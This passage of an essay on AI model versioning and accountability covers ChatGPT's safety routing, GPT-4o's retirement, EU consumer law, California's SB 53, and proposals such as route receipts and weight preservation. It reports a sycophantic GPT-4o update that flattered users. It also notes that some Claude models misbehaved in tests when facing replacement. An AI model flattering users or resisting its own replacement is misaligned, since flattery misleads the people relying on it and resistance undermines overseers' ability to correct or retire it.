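An outside researcher who hears of the case that week can select GPT-4o and send the same message a hundred times. If fifteen replies fail to mention a doctor, her reply was not unusual. The notes on the replies might also show how often ChatGPT rerouted the message in the researcher's account. The researcher still could not establish what happened in her account, because ChatGPT's memory and her earlier messages could have affected both the answer and the routing. The log that Lex analyzed that same day has this limit too, since it covers only one user.

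The researcher also has to hurry, because nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on the version she used after February 2026.

A court can order OpenAI to produce records that outsiders could not otherwise see. In their copyright dispute, The New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI objected that this would expose users' private exchanges, according to AI CERTs' *AI Model Accountability Faces GPT-5.1, NYT Clash*. A single user's case would need only her own records, so privacy should be much less of an obstacle.

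gmagazine's *The line in the response object* imagines why such records could decide a case. A lawyer files a brief with a made-up citation, and the court asks which model produced it. The law firm's logs name one model, while the provider's logs show that a classifier passed the request to another. The firm can't prove where its own document came from, and its opponent can attack the document as unreliable. A routing record would prevent the same confusion about the blood-pressure reply, provided OpenAI had kept it. But few people would sue over a fainting spell, so a court would probably never see the record.

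OpenAI could establish nearly all of it. The note on each reply implies that the company recorded which model answered, at least for a time. It knew which versions it was running, what the system prompt contained and what its router was meant to catch. If it kept the weights, its engineers could rerun the conversation many times. Because replies vary, they might never get the same words, but they could measure how often each model failed to mention a doctor.

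If GPT-4o wrote the reply, the router missed a message it should have caught, and OpenAI left a distressed user with the weaker model. If GPT-5 wrote it, the safeguard failed, and OpenAI overrode her choice of model without protecting her. The two faults need different fixes, and she can't tell which one to complain about.

### The case for holding the company responsible

There is a good argument that a user doesn't need to know which model wrote a reply to know who is responsible for it. A model can't be sued. OpenAI trained both models, built the router and sold her the subscription, so it is responsible for the reply whichever model wrote it.

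Courts have taken this approach with other chatbots. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a German case about Aesthetify, whose website chatbot allegedly called two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine when they were not. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors, who are the company's managing directors, responsible for the chatbot's claims regardless of its training data. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) cite a British Columbia case in which Air Canada was held liable for misinformation from its chatbot. In both accounts, the outcome did not depend on which model had produced the words.

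On this view, swapping models matters little as long as the standard stays in place. The Model Spec applies to all of OpenAI's models, and published safety evaluations can show how well each new one meets it. Turley defended safety routing in these terms, in a statement that Willison reproduced. Focusing too much on versions could even help a company escape blame, since it could reply that the faulty model is gone and the new one is fine.

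The argument is right that OpenAI should answer for the behavior of its models, but the record does not support the further claim that one Model Spec and published evaluations are enough to keep the company answerable.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update even though its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. It then answered for the mistake by restoring the earlier version and writing that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". This supports the company-based view. However, users could press OpenAI only because the change was abrupt enough to notice and they could compare the new version with the previous one.

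Published evaluations also missed some changes to models that kept the same name. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it described its safety testing in system cards "for big new launches", which left out routine updates to GPT-4o. The tests it published that October were much better because they scored two dated versions of GPT-5 Instant side by side, but they did not cover every model still in use. Evaluations can keep a company answerable when it swaps models if they identify the versions tested and include all the models people are still using.

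The standard for judging a model's behavior changes too. OpenAI added its section on real-world ties to the Model Spec on 27 October 2025, a month after the invented complaint. Anyone judging a reply from September would have to know which model wrote it and use the version of the Spec in force that day.

Liability can also depend on facts about the model. The families' product liability claims against OpenAI depend on a defect in ChatGPT, and experts can't easily test for one in a version they can't identify or run. The Aesthetify case did not raise this problem, because the false claim was itself the wrong and the consumer group did not have to explain why the chatbot had made it.

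Naming a specific version also lets people ask about a specific decision. Aaronson and Moreno write that accountability in AI companies is spread among executives and system designers, which makes it easy for everyone to be a little responsible and nobody to be responsible enough. A complaint that OpenAI's models are sometimes too agreeable is about no one in particular, but someone inside the company can say who approved the update of 25 April and on what evidence.

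### How a reputation passes to the next version

People learn what to expect from a model by using it, and they associate those expectations with its name. This is sensible because they can't keep retesting the model, but it misleads them when an update changes the quality that made them trust it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks GPT-4o 50 factual questions a week and has found about 2% of its answers wrong, so she now checks only one in ten, or five a week. An update then raises the error rate to 10%, but the name stays the same. On average, she will need two weeks to catch her first mistake, and by then she will have received about nine other wrong answers without checking them. Had the name changed, she might have started checking more answers on the first day.

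Someone who had learned by March 2025 that GPT-4o criticized drafts honestly had good reason to believe its praise, but that belief was least justified in the last week of April. Blame also carries over from one version to the next. The version OpenAI restored on 29 April inherited a reputation for flattery that owed much to the withdrawn version, although OpenAI's later tests found GPT-4o more sycophantic than GPT-5.

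People can wrongly apply test results from an old model to its replacement, just as they can with personal impressions. beSpacific's *Shifting Sands, A Cautionary Tale* treats GPT-4o's retirement as a warning to courts that build their own tools on a commercial model, such as a kiosk that guides people without lawyers through filing a case. Staff can limit the tool's scope and test it carefully, but they do not control the underlying model. If the tool calls an alias, those tests may stop being valid without the court knowing. If it calls a fixed snapshot, the tests remain a fair guide until the snapshot is retired, provided the rest of the tool stays the same.

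Reusing a name for a new version does little harm if the version keeps what users relied on, or if the provider tells them what to check again. A new name can still mislead if the provider presents the new model as a straightforward successor. Wu distinguishes technical succession from effective replacement, meaning that a newer model can be better on average and still fail to do what a particular person used the old one for. Adding a visible date, as in "GPT-4o (March 2025)", would let users keep the familiar name and still notice when their experience of the model was out of date.

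### What the law requires

The closest legal duty in Europe is Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which covers consumer contracts for digital services. A company may have to change a service just to keep it as the contract requires. If it makes any further change during the contract, it has to meet these conditions:

- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
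- The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
- The company informs the consumer clearly.
- If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the company also gives reasonable advance notice on a durable medium, such as an email the consumer can keep. The notice has to explain what will change, when, and what the consumer can do about it.

A consumer who suffers more than minor harm can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The consumer loses this right if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

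OpenAI complied poorly with these rules in August 2025. It told individual users about GPT-4o's removal on the day it began, so those for whom the loss was more than minor had no advance notice. From 12 August, paying customers could select GPT-4o again at no extra charge, which probably met the exception. Free users had to start paying to regain access.

Whether free users have these rights depends on how the company uses their data. The EU directive also covers people who provide personal data instead of money, unless the company uses that data only to supply the service or meet legal requirements. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to train GPT-4o, which arguably goes beyond supplying the service, so at least some free users may qualify.

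In February 2026 OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice, which a court might accept as reasonable. An EU subscriber for whom the loss was more than minor could then have cancelled free of charge until 15 March. Release notes alone may not be adequate notice because OpenAI can edit them, as it did with its entry for 7 August 2025, so a dated email to each subscriber would be safer.

Safety routing is a harder case. The duty to inform consumers in clear terms applies even to minor changes, and OpenAI's post of 2 September gave no start date. But OpenAI could argue that a safeguard for people in distress was part of keeping the service as the contract required, in which case Article 19 would not apply. What counts as a modification is uncertain enough to be one of the main questions in *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021), an academic article on the directive.

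A subscriber might gain little from even a clear breach of Article 19. The right to leave is worth only a few dollars to someone who pays monthly and can cancel anyway. The article doesn't require a company to name the model behind each reply or preserve an old one, and national law governs compensation for harm, as ECC Finland's *Digital content and services* explains. National parliaments have limited room to improve on this because the directive bars them from adding requirements on matters within its scope.

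The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed on 29 September 2025, applies to new and modified models, though it is aimed at much larger dangers than a model swap in ChatGPT. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer that releases such a model, or a "substantially modified version" of one, must publish a transparency report with the release date, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

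This could help people learn when a model has changed, but large developers set their own criteria for a substantial modification in their safety frameworks. The legislature defined catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Flattery that harms people one at a time does not qualify. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the bill, folding a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk.

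If OpenAI repeated its April 2025 update with a model above this law's threshold, it would have to issue a report only if it considered the modification substantial, and the report could omit sycophancy. The law doesn't require a report when a company retires a model or routes a message to one already in use. The state's Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties, so a user with a complaint would have to persuade the state to act. A separate California law requires developers to document their training data when they release or substantially modify a generative AI system, but that documentation wouldn't tell users how the system's behavior had changed either.

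### What each remedy would repair

Neither law would have enabled the subscriber to learn which model wrote her reply. OpenAI would have to provide most of the available remedies, voluntarily or under new rules, and each remedy restores only some of the five conditions.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model label on every reply | Knowing which model answered | Reproducing the reply |
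| Change log | Knowing when the model changed | How its behavior differs, if the entries are vague |
| Fixed versions for consumers | Reproducing behavior; avoiding unwanted updates | Changes to the system prompt, memory and router |
| Notice period | Time to save evidence, test a replacement or leave | Complaints about earlier replies |
| Preserved weights | Reproducing behavior after retirement | Who may run the model |
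| Researcher access | Independent tests against a standard | What happened in one person's conversation |

A label is the easiest of these to provide and would have helped the subscriber most. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, proposes a fuller version called a "route receipt", a short record attached to each answer. The subscriber's receipt could have shown the time, the model she requested, the model that answered, whether a safety step had intervened and which details OpenAI was withholding. It would not have included the model's reasoning or the router's code, so OpenAI could have kept its methods private.

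Schmalbach compared the public documentation of eight platforms and serving systems in April 2026. None documented a complete record of this kind that a user could keep, though several supplied parts of it. Amazon's Bedrock service returns the name of the model its prompt router chose, and OpenRouter does the same when it falls back to another model, so naming the model is technically feasible. The survey covers services for developers, not ChatGPT, and it is partly a case for Schmalbach's own design, since Schmalbach maintains the proposed format. Users would also have to trust the company issuing a receipt to report accurately.

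Change logs are harder to write well. OpenAI has called its model updates an "artisanal, multi-person effort", according to The Decoder, and their effects are difficult to measure, which is a fair excuse for an incomplete description of a new version. It doesn't excuse leaving out the date or a version number, since these take almost no effort to publish and researchers could use them to know when to test again.

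Longer notice would modestly extend what OpenAI already does for developers. It emails API customers who are using a model it plans to retire and publishes shutdown dates that their software can check automatically. It also advises them to run typical requests on the old and new models before switching. Subscribers could make the same comparison if both models stayed in the picker for a few months, and anyone with a complaint would have time to gather evidence.

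### Preserved weights and Anthropic's record

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of publicly released models and models in significant internal use. It will also keep a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model about its development and use. Its reasons include users' attachment to models, research on past models and the possibility that models have welfare of their own. Anthropic was also concerned that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

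The interviews would do little for someone with a complaint, because they record only what the model said when interviewed, so they wouldn't show what it did in a given conversation. The weights are more useful, since a company that has deleted them can't rerun the model. But reproducing a ChatGPT reply would also require the system prompt, the user's memory, the settings and the router as they were on the day of the reply. Anthropic's promise doesn't mention the equivalents for its own products.

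Anthropic also did not promise that people outside the company could use the preserved models. It let paying users keep Claude Opus 3 and offered API access on request, which it said it would grant liberally. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* presents this as an experiment and makes no commitment to do the same for other models. So far, the record includes one model that outsiders can still study. OpenAI has not promised such access to the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users lost.

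Access on request would also suit the disputes over GPT-4o. Researchers could send test conversations to a copy running on OpenAI's own computers without holding the weights. They could check whether the March 2025 version missed signs of danger more often than its successors, using OpenAI's published standard or one of their own. OpenAI would have to pay for the computers and staff, and would need the user's consent before sharing a real conversation.

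### The cost of old models

Keeping old versions available to everyone would cost much more. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available are roughly proportional to the number it serves. Based on OpenAI's release notes, if the company had let users keep every version of GPT-4o for six months after replacing it, it would have been running four old versions alongside the new one on 25 April 2025. By Anthropic's estimate, that would cost about five times as much as offering one.

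Commenters on the forum discussion *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* doubted that keeping a rarely used model available is expensive. One expected most of the cost to come from answering millions of users. Another pointed out that OpenAI had about a hundred models in its API, though a large company might be able to afford that many even if each were expensive. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much computing power a model ties up when hardly anyone uses it. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge whether another three months of GPT-4o would have been a serious expense.

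Fixed versions could also leave people with a worse model. Under the same six-month rule, OpenAI would have had to offer the sycophantic version of GPT-4o until late October 2025, and the people who most enjoyed its flattery would have been the most likely to keep using it. Any such rule therefore needs a safety exception, like the one in OpenAI's API policy. A company should have to state its reason publicly on the day it withdraws a version, so that it can't use the exception as an excuse.

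Courts and researchers may most need to examine the versions that are too unsafe for consumers. OpenAI withdrew the April update from ChatGPT within days and could still have kept a copy for testing. Wu argues that users should have a formal way to report how a change would affect them before the company makes it, because they know of uses that the company's tests miss. Wu acknowledges that there is little evidence yet on which of these arrangements work. OpenAI could start collecting evidence by putting a model name on every reply and counting how many complaints it can then trace to a cause.
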